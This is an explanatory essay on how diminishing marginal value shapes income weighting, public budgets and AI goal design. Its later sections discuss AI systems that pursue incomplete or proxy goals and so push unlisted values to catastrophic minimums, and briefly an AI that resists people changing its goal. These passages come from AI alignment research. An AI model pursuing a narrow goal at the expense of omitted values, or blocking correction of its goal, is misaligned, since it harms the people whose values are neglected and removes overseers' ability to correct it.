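Surveys avoid the problem of risk by asking people how happy or satisfied they are, usually on a numbered scale. Researchers then compare the answers of people with different incomes and look for the η that best fits the pattern. *The Marginal Utility of Income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2007; journal version 2008) did this with six surveys that covered more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. Four were cross-sectional, which means they interviewed different people each time, and two were panels, which returned to the same people.

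*The Marginal Utility of Income* gives six estimates, ranging from 1.19 to 1.34, and a combined figure of 1.26. At 1.26, doubling a person's income cuts the value of an extra pound to about 42 per cent of its previous level, because 2 to the power of −1.26 is about 0.42. Doubling it again cuts the value to about 17 per cent of the original. For the first doubling, the lowest and highest estimates give 44 and 40 per cent, so the choice of survey makes little difference for income differences of this size.

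The six estimates agree closely, but they all share some assumptions. One is that the step from 6 to 7 on the scale is the same increase in happiness as the step from 8 to 9. If people near the top need a larger improvement before they move up a point, the method will overstate how fast money loses value. Layard and colleagues found some evidence of this bias, but correcting for it only lowered the combined estimate to 1.24.

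Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, made a more radical objection. They argued that the answers only sort people into ordered categories, so stretching or squeezing the scale can reverse almost any comparison between the average happiness of two groups. Hicks and Allen had made the same objection about choices. Bond and Lang's argument means that the number 1.26 depends on how people use the scale as well as on how they feel. The ordinary reading of the scale may still be right, and some of the reversals would require extreme stretching.

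Income may also not be the only cause of the gap in well-being between richer and poorer people. Richer people tend to be healthier, and cheerful people may find it easier to earn more. Following the same people over time removes some of these differences, but people get used to a new income, so the result may depend on how long after a pay rise they are surveyed.

### Does happiness level off?

A single curve fitted to all incomes could hide a point at which more money stops helping. Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, thought they had found such a point in more than 450,000 answers from a Gallup survey of Americans. People's ratings of their lives as a whole kept rising with income, but their reports of whether they had felt happy, sad or worried the day before stopped improving at about $75,000 a year.

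Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found that average happiness rose with the logarithm of income, as steeply above $80,000 as below it, with no plateau. He used a phone app to ask about 33,000 working American adults how they felt at that moment, and collected about 1.7 million answers on a continuous scale.

Each further dollar still adds less value on a logarithmic curve, so newspapers are mistaken when they report, as they sometimes do, that this result shows money does not have diminishing value. The two studies disagreed about whether η stays near 1 at high incomes or the value of further money falls to zero.

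Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked together on the disagreement, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and published *Income and emotional well-being* in 2023. When they reanalysed Killingsworth's data, they found a plateau only among the unhappiest people, roughly the bottom fifth. In this group, people with higher incomes were less unhappy, but only up to about 100,000 dollars. Among happier people, happiness kept rising with the logarithm of income, and in the happiest group it rose faster at high incomes. Averaging everyone together had hidden these differences.

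The joint paper also explained the earlier result. Kahneman and Deaton's survey had asked yes-or-no questions, and most people said they had been happy the day before. Someone who already answers yes to such a question has no way to report becoming happier, so the survey could detect only people becoming less miserable.

In *Money and Happiness: Extended Evidence Against Satiation* (2024), Killingsworth compared his earlier respondents with samples of very wealthy people. The wealthy were considerably more satisfied with their lives than people on middle incomes, and this gap was nearly three times as large as the one between middle and low incomes. This is strong evidence that life satisfaction does not plateau at 75,000 or 100,000 dollars, but it does not show how much of the difference the money caused.

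Trials that give money away at random are better evidence about cause. *Wealth redistribution promotes happiness* (Dwyer and Dunn, 2022) studied 200 people in seven countries who each received 10,000 dollars. They became happier than a comparison group, and recipients in the poorer countries gained about three times as much happiness as those in the richer ones. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller and colleagues, 2024) reported on a trial that gave 1,000 low-income Americans 1,000 dollars a month for three years. The recipients' stress and mental distress fell in the first year, but the improvement had faded by the second. So the value of extra money seems to fall as income rises, but an estimate made soon after the payment may exaggerate its long-term effect.

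### Willingness to pay

For goods other than money, economists often ask people how much they would pay, or infer it from what they do pay. House prices near a park, for instance, give some idea of what the park is worth to nearby residents. Suppose a visitor would pay twelve pounds for a first trip to the museum this year, eight for a second and five for a third. These sums are small compared with the visitor's income, so a pound is worth about the same to them throughout, and the falling offers show how the value of a visit falls. The offers are exchange rates between visits and money, so Hicks and Allen's objection does not apply to them.

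The method goes wrong when somebody compares rich and poor people's offers as if a pound were worth the same to both. If η is 1.26, a household on 80,000 pounds a year will pay nearly six times as much as one on 20,000 for something that benefits both equally. A city that built parks wherever residents would pay most for them would therefore tend to build them in rich districts, even if poorer residents would enjoy them more.

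The wording of the question matters too. *Anomalies: The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1991) describes an experiment in which some people received a coffee mug and others did not. The typical owner wanted about seven dollars to sell the mug, while the typical buyer would pay less than three. A curve based on the prices people ask will therefore differ from one based on the prices they would pay, and there may be no neutral way to choose between the two.

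People can also say they would pay nearly the same amount for very different quantities, as a later section describes for numbers of lives. Value then seems to fall steeply, but the respondents may hardly have noticed the quantity. Governments still use willingness to pay for many purposes, including setting official values for preventing a death.

### The figures that governments use

HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* tells British officials how to compare the costs and benefits of public spending. If a proposal affects rich and poor households differently, officials may multiply each group's gains and losses by a welfare weight. To calculate the weight, they first adjust incomes for household size, because a single person lives better on a given income than a family of four does. They then divide the national median income by the group's median income and raise the result to the power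 of 1.3.

A group with half the national median income gets a weight of about 2.46, so 1,000 pounds for that group counts as 2,460. A group with twice the median gets a weight of about 0.41. Officials must show the unweighted figures beside the weighted ones, which is sensible because small changes in η can determine whether a scheme looks worthwhile.

| η | Weight at half the median income | Weight at twice the median income | Largest loss to the richer group that a £1 million gain to the poorer one would justify |
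|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | £4.0 million |
| 1.25 | 2.38 | 0.42 | £5.7 million |
| 1.3 | 2.46 | 0.41 | £6.1 million |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 0.35 | £8.0 million |

The Treasury has also used a different elasticity for comparing people at different times. If people in the future are richer, a pound will be worth less to them, so officials give future benefits less weight. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026) set the discount rate at 3.5 per cent a year. Two percentage points came from multiplying expected growth of 2 per cent by an elasticity (η) of 1.0, and the other 1.5 allowed for impatience and the risk of catastrophe. The guidance cited estimates of 1.3 and 1.5 for η but kept the 2003 value of 1.0. With an η of 1.3, the same formula would have given a rate of 4.1 per cent.

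In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review commissioned by the Treasury, the economists Freeman and Groom (2026) put the plausible range of η for Britain at 1 to 1.5 and recommended 1.25 for both discounting and welfare weights. In November 2026 the University of York (2026) reported that the government had cut the headline discount rate to 3 per cent, and had accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. The new rate is consistent with more than one value of the elasticity η. Freeman and Groom reached 3 per cent with an η of 1.25 and several other changes, but the old formula also gives 3 per cent if η stays at 1.0 and expected growth drops to 1.5 per cent. Anyone who applies the welfare weights should therefore check whether the edition in force still has the exponent of 1.3 that the Treasury published in February.

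In November 2023, the White House budget office revised Circular A-4, its guidance on analysing regulations, so that agencies could weight costs and benefits by income, with an η of 1.4. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the office to revoke the revision and restore the 2003 version, under which agencies should describe separately who gains and who loses.

That reversal was not based on any new measurement of η. Hammitt (2026) argues that one person's well-being cannot be compared objectively with another's, and that every method of estimating how the value of income differs between people needs strong assumptions. He concludes that officials have to choose the weights by judgement. This seems right, though the evidence still limits what a reasonable official can choose. For example, setting η at zero means assuming that a thousand pounds does as much for a millionaire as for a family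 that cannot pay its rent.

### Before trusting a curve

A reader of a published curve should first check which quantities the data covered. Freeman and Groom's range of 1 to 1.5 for η is narrow enough for comparing ordinary households, but not for judging vast fortunes. Suppose a person's income grows a thousandfold. The whole increase is worth about ten times as much as the first doubling if η is 1, about five times as much if η is 1.26, and only a little over three times as much if η is 1.5. We cannot tell from surveys of people on ordinary incomes which value is right for a world a thousand times richer.

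The unit can matter even more than the range. Suppose a person who owns 100,000 dollars only just refuses to risk 100 dollars to win 110. The refusal implies an η of about 90 if the relevant quantity is everything they own, but about 0.9, a hundred times smaller, if they were thinking only of the 1,000 dollars they have to spend this month. An elasticity therefore means little unless its user knows whether it refers to wealth, yearly income or spending money, and whether it describes a person or a household.

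The curve may describe only how recipients value extra income, or it may also reflect a view about fairness. HM Treasury calls its 1.3 an estimate of how quickly extra income loses value to the people who receive it. Freeman and Groom call the same number an inequality aversion parameter, which makes it partly a view about fairness. An official who took 1.3 as a fact about satisfaction and then gave the poor extra priority for fairness might count the same concern twice.

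A curve for money also does not transfer to the things that money buys. In its discounting guidance, the Treasury used a lower rate of 1.5 per cent for health because it held that an extra year of life does not become less valuable as people grow richer. Under those rules, a year of life gained thirty years from now counted for 64 per cent as much as one gained today, while a sum of money received then counted for only 36 per cent as much.

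## How to divide resources between competing values

A planner who has some idea of how fast the returns to spending on each value diminish can test any division of a budget. The last unit spent on each value should do the same amount of good. If it does less good in one place than it would elsewhere, the planner can do better by moving it. Economists call this rule the equimarginal principle.

Suppose the city council has 100 units of money to divide between health and art. It gives health a weight of 0.6 and art a weight of 0.4, so when both have the same amount, a further unit adds one and a half times as much value if spent on health rather than art. If each value grows with the logarithm of the money spent on it, a further unit adds the weight divided by the amount already spent. With 50 units each, a further unit would add 0.012 if spent on health and 0.008 if spent on art, so the council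 should move money from art to health. It should stop at 60 units for health and 40 for art, where a further unit adds 0.01 either way.

If both values are linear, each unit adds 0.6 when spent on health and 0.4 when spent on art, no matter how many units each has already received. The council therefore does best by giving all 100 units to health. This would also be true if the weights were 0.51 and 0.49.

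Other curves give results in between. With an elasticity of η, another unit spent on health adds 0.6/x^η, where x is the amount already spent on health, and another unit spent on art adds 0.4/(100 − x)^η. The two gains are equal when the ratio of health spending to art spending is (0.6/0.4)^(1/η), so each share is proportional to its weight raised to the power 1/η.

| η | Units for health | Units for art | Cost of having the weights the wrong way round |
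|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 100 | 0 | 33% of the budget |
| 0.1 | 98 | 2 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 69 | 31 | 15% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 60 | 40 | 8% |
| 2 | 55 | 45 | 4% |
| 10 | 51 | 49 | under 1% |

The rule gives the best division only if each further unit of spending adds less value than the one before. If value grew with the square of spending, the two marginal values would be equal at 40 units for health and 60 for art, which is the worst possible division. It would produce 2,400 points of value, while giving everything to health would produce 6,000.

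### What a mistake about the weights costs

The last column of the table shows what happens if the council has the weights backwards, so that art really deserves 0.6 and health 0.4. A council with linear values has spent everything on health, so it gets 40 points when it could have had 60, a loss of a third.

A council with logarithmic values spends 60 on health and 40 on art when it should have spent 40 on health and 60 on art. Its loss is 0.2 × ln(60/40), or about 0.081, which is as bad as losing about 8 per cent of the budget and spending the rest correctly.

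A very gentle curve gives no such protection. At an η of 0.1, the council still spends nearly everything on health, and its mistake is equivalent to about the same budget cut as under linear values. (The equivalent cut is slightly larger because the council loses 32 per cent of the achievable value, and on a curve it takes a budget cut of more than 32 per cent to lose that much.) Diminishing value therefore changes the division only if values diminish fast enough over the amounts in question.

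Small mistakes do little harm when the best division gives something to both values. At that division, a unit adds the same value in either place, so moving one gains almost as much as it loses. If 60 and 40 is right for the logarithmic council, moving one unit from health to art takes away 0.0101 and adds 0.0099. Moving the tenth unit loses nearly twenty times as much as moving the first, because by then health has too little money and art has too much. The total loss therefore grows roughly with the square of the error. An error of five units is equivalent to losing about 0.5 per cent of the budget, an error of ten to losing 2 per cent, and an error of twenty to losing 8 per cent.

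The logarithmic council can still lose a lot if it chooses a split near either end of the range. Giving art one unit instead of 40 would be as bad as losing 69 per cent of its budget. Some mistakes by a linear council, on the other hand, do little harm. If it believes the weights are 0.51 and 0.49 when they are the reverse, it spends its whole budget on the wrong option but loses only 4 per cent of the achievable value.

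### Armstrong's robot

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used a similar calculation to explain why people fear machines that pursue a single goal. In *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), he imagined a robot on a row of three squares, with the middle one empty. Each turn, the robot can move one square or stay still.

The robot's reward is either one point for every turn on the left square or one point for every turn on the right square. It gives the left square a 50.1 per cent chance of being the one that counts, and it cannot find out more. To earn the most points on average, it should go to the left square and stay there for ever, even though the two probabilities differ by only 0.2 percentage points.

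The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people make it a target. Armstrong argued that the robot is behaving correctly, even though it looks like a case of this law. Someone might care only about the right-hand square and have to approve the robot's policy before learning which square it will consider likelier. That person should accept a policy of always serving the likelier square, and would object only after learning the odds. The policy gives them an even chance of getting every turn, whereas a robot that went back and forth would waste turns moving between the squares.

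Armstrong then made the rewards diminish slightly. Once the robot has spent n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1) points. With natural logarithms, the reward is 0.13 points after a thousand turns and 0.07 after a million, so after many turns it hardly changes from one turn to the next. He also made later points count for less than earlier ones, since otherwise the robot would have no best policy. However strongly the robot favours one square, as long as it isn't certain, its best policy is now to keep returning to both squares for ever. The reward for staying put shrinks towards zero while the neglected square keeps its value, so eventually it is worth switching.

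The robot will try the less likely square sooner or later, but this can take a very long time. Suppose the first turn on a new square is worth one point, and ignore travel time and the discount on later points. A robot that is 60 per cent sure of the left square should try the right one after about two turns. A robot that is 90 per cent sure should wait about 3,000 turns, and one that is 99 per cent sure should wait about 10^42. So the robot never abandons either value for good, but it may give the less likely one almost nothing within any period that matters.

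He attributes the fear to people's own values not being linear. If they were, a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun could be just as good as one with both, and most people don't think it would be. In his more exact version, two small changes to the world, one good and one bad, together leave it as good as before. If both become a million times larger, he expects the result to be much worse in most cases.

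This is a plausible account of why a world of friendship without fun is unattractive. It explains less about the fear that a machine will pursue something nobody wanted at all. Armstrong allowed for that fear. He thought people need not worry unduly if the machine weighs all the candidate goals by their probability, puts them on a common scale and accounts for any diminishing returns, and if the right goal is among them and has not had its probability marked down. He considered this last condition the hardest to ensure, and the next section covers what happens when it fails.

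### The shape of the frontier

Even with linear values, a planner will compromise if some option serves both values well. Armstrong gave the robot two more squares, each worth 0.7 points towards one goal and 0.5 towards the other. The robot should now settle on the new square that favours the left goal, because it is worth about 0.60 points a turn on average, compared with 0.50 for the pure left square.

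In another version, each new square gives 1.5 points to one goal and takes 0.1 from the other. The robot again chooses the square that favours the left goal, and the right goal ends up worse off than if the robot had done nothing. Armstrong at first said the two versions differed in whether the goals produced an overall gain or loss. A commenter pointed out that the harmful square has the larger total, 1.4 points against 1.2, and Armstrong conceded that his wording was wrong.

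When two values have diminishing returns, a small change in their weights changes the best division of resources only slightly, because the Pareto frontier bulges outwards. If a council has 100 units of money, and health and art are each worth the square root of the money spent on them, it can have 10 points of health and no art, or the reverse. Splitting the money evenly gives about 7.1 points of each, which is more than the 5 points of each at the midpoint between those extremes.

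If both values are linear, the frontier is a straight line, and an even split gives the midpoint. Unless the weights are equal, the best choice is at one end, and a tiny change in the weights can move the council's best choice to the other end. The frontier can also bend inwards. If Armstrong's first robot went back and forth without stopping, it would spend half its turns in the middle and a quarter on each end square. On average, that is worse for both goals than tossing a coin once to choose an end square and staying there.

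### Putting values on one scale

Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 mean nothing until someone defines one point of health and one point of art. Armstrong faced this problem in a plan to combine all of a person's preferences into one utility function that an AI could follow. He described it in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019).

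Armstrong's plan starts from what he calls partial preferences, narrow judgements such as wanting a friend to come along to the cinema. A computer would generalise from these to preferences about films and company, put them on a common scale, weight them by how strongly the person feels, and combine them. It would also adjust the weights to reflect people's preferences about their own preferences, such as wanting to care more about staying thin and less about cake. Armstrong wanted a single utility function because he thought that inconsistent preferences tend to drift, and that the order in which people meet their options can decide what they choose. He gave the plan a 10 per cent chance of working. *Full toy model for preference learning*, which applies the procedure to a simple agent, suggests there may be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences.

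Armstrong put the preferences on a common scale using mean-max normalisation, which sets the best possible outcome for each preference at 1 and the average outcome at 0. Suppose a town is choosing one of ten sites for a festival. Ann will be happy only if it is by the river, and Ben will be happy anywhere else. If a happy resident counts as 1 and an unhappy one as 0, all ten sites tie with a total score of 1.

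Mean-max normalisation breaks the tie. Ann's average over the ten sites is 0.1, so her favourite is 0.9 above it. Ben's average is 0.9, so a site he likes is only 0.1 above it. When the town rescales both gaps to 1, the riverside scores 1 for Ann and −9 for Ben, and Ben wins easily. The method gives a lot of power to people who would be happy with most options.

*Normalising utility as willingness to pay* explains such methods by asking how much of their own utility people would give up to take over a decision. Under min-max normalisation, they would be taking it from an enemy who would make the worst possible choices for them. The difference between best and worst is the same for Ann and Ben, so this method leaves the tie in place. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues that the most plausible way to give everyone an equal say is to give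 every person's scores the same variance, a measure of how widely they spread around their average. Ann's and Ben's scores already have the same variance, so they tie on this method too.

*Best utility normalisation method to date?* objects that the random choice behind the mean-max method's "average outcome" is not well defined. If the festival organisers list nine positions for the stage by the river as separate sites, Ann and Ben both have an average of 0.5 and the tie returns, even though nothing about the festival or the residents has changed. A planner who uses this method should therefore check how the list of options was drawn up and whether a different list would change the choice.

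Scaling also matters when planners are unsure how fast a value diminishes. A commenter on Armstrong's robot worried that if a planner averages several possible curves, the one that falls most slowly will dominate. Suppose the council thinks the value of art has a 90 per cent chance of being logarithmic and a 10 per cent chance of being linear. With 1,000 units already spent, the logarithmic possibility contributes 0.0009 to the value of a further unit and the linear one contributes 0.1, so the council would behave almost as if the value of art were certainly linear.

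Armstrong replied that the planner should normalise the curves. If both rise from 0 at one unit to 1 at a thousand, the contributions become 0.00013 and 0.00010, which are much closer to equal. But the council can only scale the curves this way if it knows roughly how large its budget could become.

All these methods assume that the values can be measured on a common scale. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that utility functions neglect the possibility that human values are incommensurable, a problem covered in a later section.

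### Adding values or protecting the worst-served

A planner with a common scale still has to decide how to combine the scores. If the planner simply adds them, a large gain for one value can make up for a heavy loss to another. Under the opposite approach, maximin, the planner considers only the value that is doing worst and tries to improve it.

Armstrong proposed adding up preferences about the world, such as wanting the economy to grow. He thought that preferences about oneself, such as wanting to believe only the truth, are more fragile, so he would combine them with a smooth minimum, a formula that gives most of the weight to the lowest score but some to the others. For example, a person who wants to be both a good parent and a good musician might not accept any amount of musical success in return for neglecting their children.

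For the council, choosing between adding up the scores and protecting the lowest one is much the same as choosing η. If the score for each value is the money spent on it, maximin splits the budget 50–50, whatever the weights. The shares in the table approach the same split as η grows. A council that wants to protect whichever value is doing worse therefore either believes the curve is steep or wants to act as if it were.

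*Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) tests several compromises between adding scores and maximin on simulated agents. In the most successful one, a gain of x on an objective counts as ln(x + 1), a loss of x counts as 1 − e^x, and the agent adds up the results. A gain of 3 is worth about 1.4 and a loss of 3 about −19. It would take a gain of nearly 200 million on another objective to make up for that loss, so the method comes close to a veto on serious losses even though it adds scores.

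Smith and colleagues gave the agents tasks such as delivering bottles without dropping any. Each agent had one reward for doing the task and another for avoiding damage. They compared the new formula with a method they regarded as the state of the art, which prioritized avoiding damage up to a set threshold. All the methods eventually learned the tasks about equally well, so the comparison mainly measured mistakes made during training. With breakable bottles, the new formula averaged 5.6 points during training, compared with 2.6 for the threshold method. In a task where the agent should close doors behind it, the two methods were almost level, at 4.3 and 4.5 respectively.

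The results also depended on the scales. Smith and colleagues tried a formula that values a gain of x at 1 − e^(−x). Under this formula, a gain of 5 is worth 0.993 and a gain of 500 is worth 1, so the agent can hardly tell them apart. When they multiplied the reward for doing the bottle task by 100, this formula's score fell from 4.6 to −16.3, while the score of the formula with the logarithm stayed above 5. But when they multiplied the penalty for damage by 100 instead, the score of the formula with the logarithm fell to −4.3. An agent that protects the worst-served value still needs a good common scale, because the scale determines which value counts as worst served.

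Strict protection can also stop a planner from doing anything. Suppose there are twenty values, and each action has an independent one in ten chance of slightly harming each of them. Only about 12 per cent of actions will harm none of the values, and a planner that insists on maximin will prefer doing nothing to any of the other actions. Smith and colleagues call this decision paralysis and suggest that the planner ask a human for help when it happens.

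The same choice arises when the values belong to different people. If 60 residents want the budget spent on health, 40 want it spent on art, and all their preferences are linear and equally strong, maximising the total gives the 40 nothing. *Combining individual preference utility functions* warns that simple summing may give a majority too much power. It also notes that many preferences are about how other people should live, and suggests leaving out any wish for others to suffer. That would still leave difficult cases, such as wanting higher status than one's neighbours.

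### When one good can replace another

How well one good can make up for the lack of another also depends on η, as long as the planner adds their values. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which in this case equals 1/η. The council can use it to decide what to do when one of its goods becomes more expensive.

Suppose the price of art doubles. The council should compare the value added by each unit of money, not by each unit of art. With logarithmic values, it should still spend 40 units on art and accept half as much art. With an η of 2, it should raise its spending on art from 45 units to 54, because the lack of art has become serious and extra health is a poor replacement. With an η of one half, it should cut its spending on art from 31 units to 18, because extra health makes up for much of the lost art.

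Armstrong also argued that a machine weighing many candidate goals would put its effort into the easy ones and do little for the hard ones, which might include what people really want. He proposed normalisation as a remedy. The council's figures suggest that this neglect also depends on how quickly marginal value falls. When something becomes expensive, the planner abandons it if its marginal value falls slowly, but spends more on it if its marginal value falls quickly.

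When the amount of one good changes the value of another, a separate curve for each is not enough. A new concert hall may add less to a city that already has a good theatre, because many people would be equally happy with an evening at either. In other cases, one good is worth little without another. A council that kept buying ambulances because it had few of them would waste its money if it had nobody to drive them. Before relying on the equal-margin rule, a planner should ask whether the last unit of each good would still add the same value if the city had much less of the others.

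### Does a small change in the weights matter?

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong used these ideas to compare an AI that gives two moral theories equal weight with one that weights them 45 to 55. He expected a powerful AI to produce a very different world in each case, but said that "the quality of the outcome shouldn't change a lot". He thought people's own views are vague enough that if an even split would not be a disaster, a slightly uneven one should not be either.

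The council's budget fits the pattern that Armstrong described. Suppose the right weights are 0.45 for health and 0.55 for art, but the council thinks they are equal and splits the money evenly. With logarithmic values, the best division is 45 and 55, and the mistake costs half a per cent of the budget. With an η of 0.1, the best division is about 12 and 88, which is far from an even split, but the mistake still costs only about 4 per cent of the budget.

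The claim is weaker for linear values. A council that thinks the weights are equal has no reason to prefer one division over another, so it might spend everything on health. By the right weights, it would then get 45 points when it could have had 55, a loss of 18 per cent. Whether that is a large change in quality depends on what is at stake, since 18 per cent of a city's arts budget matters much less than 18 per cent of everything humanity could ever achieve.

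Armstrong's own example is harder than the council's. His two theories were total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, and average utilitarianism, which ranks them by well-being per person. Suppose 100 units of resources are shared equally, and each person's well-being is the square root of their share, minus 1. One person would give a total and an average of 9. Twenty-five people would give a total of 25, the highest possible, and an average of 1. A compromise of four people would give a total of 16 and an average of 4, both below the midpoints between the extremes (17 and 5). The frontier bends inwards even though each person gains less from each further unit of resources. A planner who adds the two weighted scores will therefore tend to jump between very different population sizes as the weights change.

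Armstrong accepted that neither theory, nor any mixture of the two, would be good enough alone, because both leave out much of what people care about. He expected the outcome to be safe only once all of a person's preferences were included. His claim about small changes in the weights therefore depends on the rest of the plan working.

The researcher Wei Dai objected to deliberate compromise in the comments on Armstrong's *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019). He argued that an AI that permanently hedges between values people might have may waste an astronomical amount of resources on values they don't have. Armstrong replied that the loss could be acceptable if maximising a single candidate would probably go wrong, especially for those who, like him, think human values have diminishing marginal utility in resources.

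Whether to split resources between two candidate values or back one depends heavily on how value grows with resources. Suppose only one of the candidates is real. An even split gives the real value half the resources, while backing one candidate gives it either everything or nothing. If the real value grows with the square root of resources, half the resources provide 71 per cent of the achievable value, so splitting is better whenever the chance of backing the wrong candidate is above 29 per cent. If the real value is satiable and reaches 99 per cent of its ceiling with half the resources, splitting is better whenever that chance is above 1 per cent. If it is linear, splitting is better only when the chance is above 50 per cent, which is never the case for someone who backs the likelier candidate.

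## How a division among diminishing values can still end in catastrophe

Diminishing value protects a planner who gets the weights somewhat wrong. It may not help if the planner has forgotten a value or drawn the curves incorrectly, if one of the values is linear, or if two are directly opposed. In any of these cases, a planner can follow the equal-margin rule exactly and still produce a terrible result.

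### Leaving out a value

Suppose a city council has 90 units of money for three equally important values: health, art and clean water. The best division gives 30 units to each. If the official who writes the plan forgets clean water, it gets nothing, and health and art get 45 units each. How bad this mistake is depends on how each value grows with x, the amount spent on it.

| Value of x units | Total with 30 units each | Total with 45, 45 and 0 | Loss |
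|---|---|---|---|
| x (linear) | 90 | 90 | none |
| 1 − exp(−x/30) (bounded) | 1.90 | 1.55 | 18% |
| 1 − exp(−x/5) (bounded, with a steeper start) | 2.99 | 2.00 | 33% |
| ln x (logarithmic) | 10.2 | minus infinity | unlimited |

If the values are linear, the council loses nothing by forgetting water, because the money does just as much good elsewhere. On the steeper bounded curve, it loses almost all that one of its three values could contribute. On the logarithmic curve, the loss is unlimited, because the logarithm falls toward negative infinity as spending approaches zero. So the valuable first units that make compromise attractive also make forgetting a value more harmful.

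*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about goals that omit some of what a person values. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot pursues a goal that includes only some of these attributes. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

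They first showed that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its goal will be at its minimum. If one were higher, the robot could reduce it and use the freed resources for something in its goal. This need not be a disaster. If the worst that can happen to clean water is that nobody spends money on it, a council with the first bounded curve loses only 18 per cent.

Their main theorem shows that, for any level of utility, however terrible, the robot will eventually push the person's utility to that level or below if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The theorem requires that, for every level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a compact set. Roughly, this means that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. If this condition fails, a robot could pursue at least one incomplete goal for ever while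 utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

The floor matters because a value can have a limit on how much good it adds and still have no limit on how much harm its loss does. In the council's example, suppose the planner can also raise money by letting factories pay to pollute the river, which counts as negative spending on clean water. If the planner raises 60 units this way, health and art get 75 each. On the first bounded curve, the total drops from 1.90 to about −4.6, because the curve gets steeper the further spending falls below zero.

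Diminishing returns help to make the theorem apply. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the set is compact if three conditions hold. First, the marginal value of each attribute, divided by its marginal cost, never rises as the attribute grows and approaches zero. Second, total value and total cost are each a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute. Third, no marginal cost falls below some fixed positive amount. Diminishing value is one way to meet the first condition, but the ratio can also fall because further units cost more.

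In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example, value is linear, but each further gain in one attribute requires giving up more of the others. A company that recommends online content cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Its utility is the sum of the four, but the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that pursues only two of them and lets the others fall to zero ends up with about 7.1 of each of those two, for a total of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's graphs show utility rising at first and then falling below its starting level, whichever two attributes the company chooses.

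If value and cost were both linear and every attribute had the same ratio of value to cost, the robot could keep moving resources from one attribute to another without changing the total value. So in this model, diminishing returns help guarantee catastrophe. But the model also assumes that the robot never stops and that the floors are extremely low, so a council with a fixed budget and a law against polluting rivers is in much less danger.

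One warning sign is that something left out of the plan keeps getting worse while everything in it improves. Another is that the plan reduces some good to the legal minimum.

The best reply is that the planner does not need an accurate weight for the missing value. If the council gives water a weight of 1 per cent when a third would be right, the resulting loss on the logarithmic curve is as bad as losing about 60 per cent of the budget. That is severe, but far better than the unlimited loss from giving water no weight. This helps only if somebody thinks to include water.

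Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest having the robot leave everything outside its goal unchanged. Any gain it makes will then be real, though they admit that protecting a large and unknown set of attributes would be hard.

They also suggest that people keep changing the robot's goal. Suppose the council spends 60 units on health, 20 on art and 10 on water, and can give the robot only two goals at a time. Under logarithmic values, it should name water, where a further unit does the most good, and health, where it does the least, and hold art steady. The robot moves both to 35. After three rounds of this, every amount is within 2.5 units of the ideal 30. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the procedure leads to the best possible state if utility is concave and costs are convex (each further unit takes at least as many resources as the last). It works only if people can tell which attributes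 matter most at each step and the robot does not stop them from changing its goal.

### One linear value

A single linear value can absorb nearly all of a large budget. Suppose a planner divides a budget between x and y to maximise ln x + 0.01y. A further unit of x adds 1/x, and a further unit of y always adds 0.01, so the planner stops adding to x at 100 units. With a budget of 1,000, x gets 100 units and y gets 900. With a budget of a million, x still gets 100 units, or 0.01 per cent of the total.

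Whether this harms the people who care about x depends on the true shape of their value curve. They lose little if 100 units satisfy them almost completely. But if their value really is logarithmic, having 100 units instead of a million deprives them of 9.2 points, twice the 4.6 they gained by going from one unit to 100.

The planner may stop adding to a satiable value before that value is nearly satisfied. If x has a value of 1 − exp(−x/30), the planner stops at about 36 units, 70 per cent of the way to the ceiling. If y counted for only 0.001 per unit, the planner would continue to about 105 units, or 97 per cent. So a satiable value that competes with a linear one ends up nearly satisfied only if each unit of the linear value counts for little enough.

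Rising prices can also reduce an adequate amount of x to an inadequate one. As with the council's spending on art, a planner with a logarithmic curve does not spend more on x when its price rises. If x is land for people to live on, and spending on y drives up the price of land a hundredfold, the planner's 100 units of money buy only one unit of land.

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI, applies similar reasoning to a very rich society. As people get richer, more of their spending should go to whichever preferences diminish most slowly. This is some reason to expect more altruism, since people tend to satisfy their personal needs sooner than their concern for others. But selfish preferences can be linear too. Someone might want more years of bliss, copies of themselves, galaxies to own or shrines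 in their honour. According to the essay, billionaires also give away only about 50 billion dollars a year, or about 6 per cent of what their wealth could earn at a 5 per cent return. This is weak evidence about people who are millions of times richer, but it does not suggest that wealth alone will make people generous.

The linear value may even be something nobody wanted for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a simple model in which an agent earns a large reward for reaching its final goal but then has to spend a long time in a state where it earns nothing useful. If the designer adds a small reward for reaching an intermediate state, an agent that maximises its average reward will stay there for ever. A council that valued money in the bank for its own sake could make a similar mistake and keep saving when it should spend.

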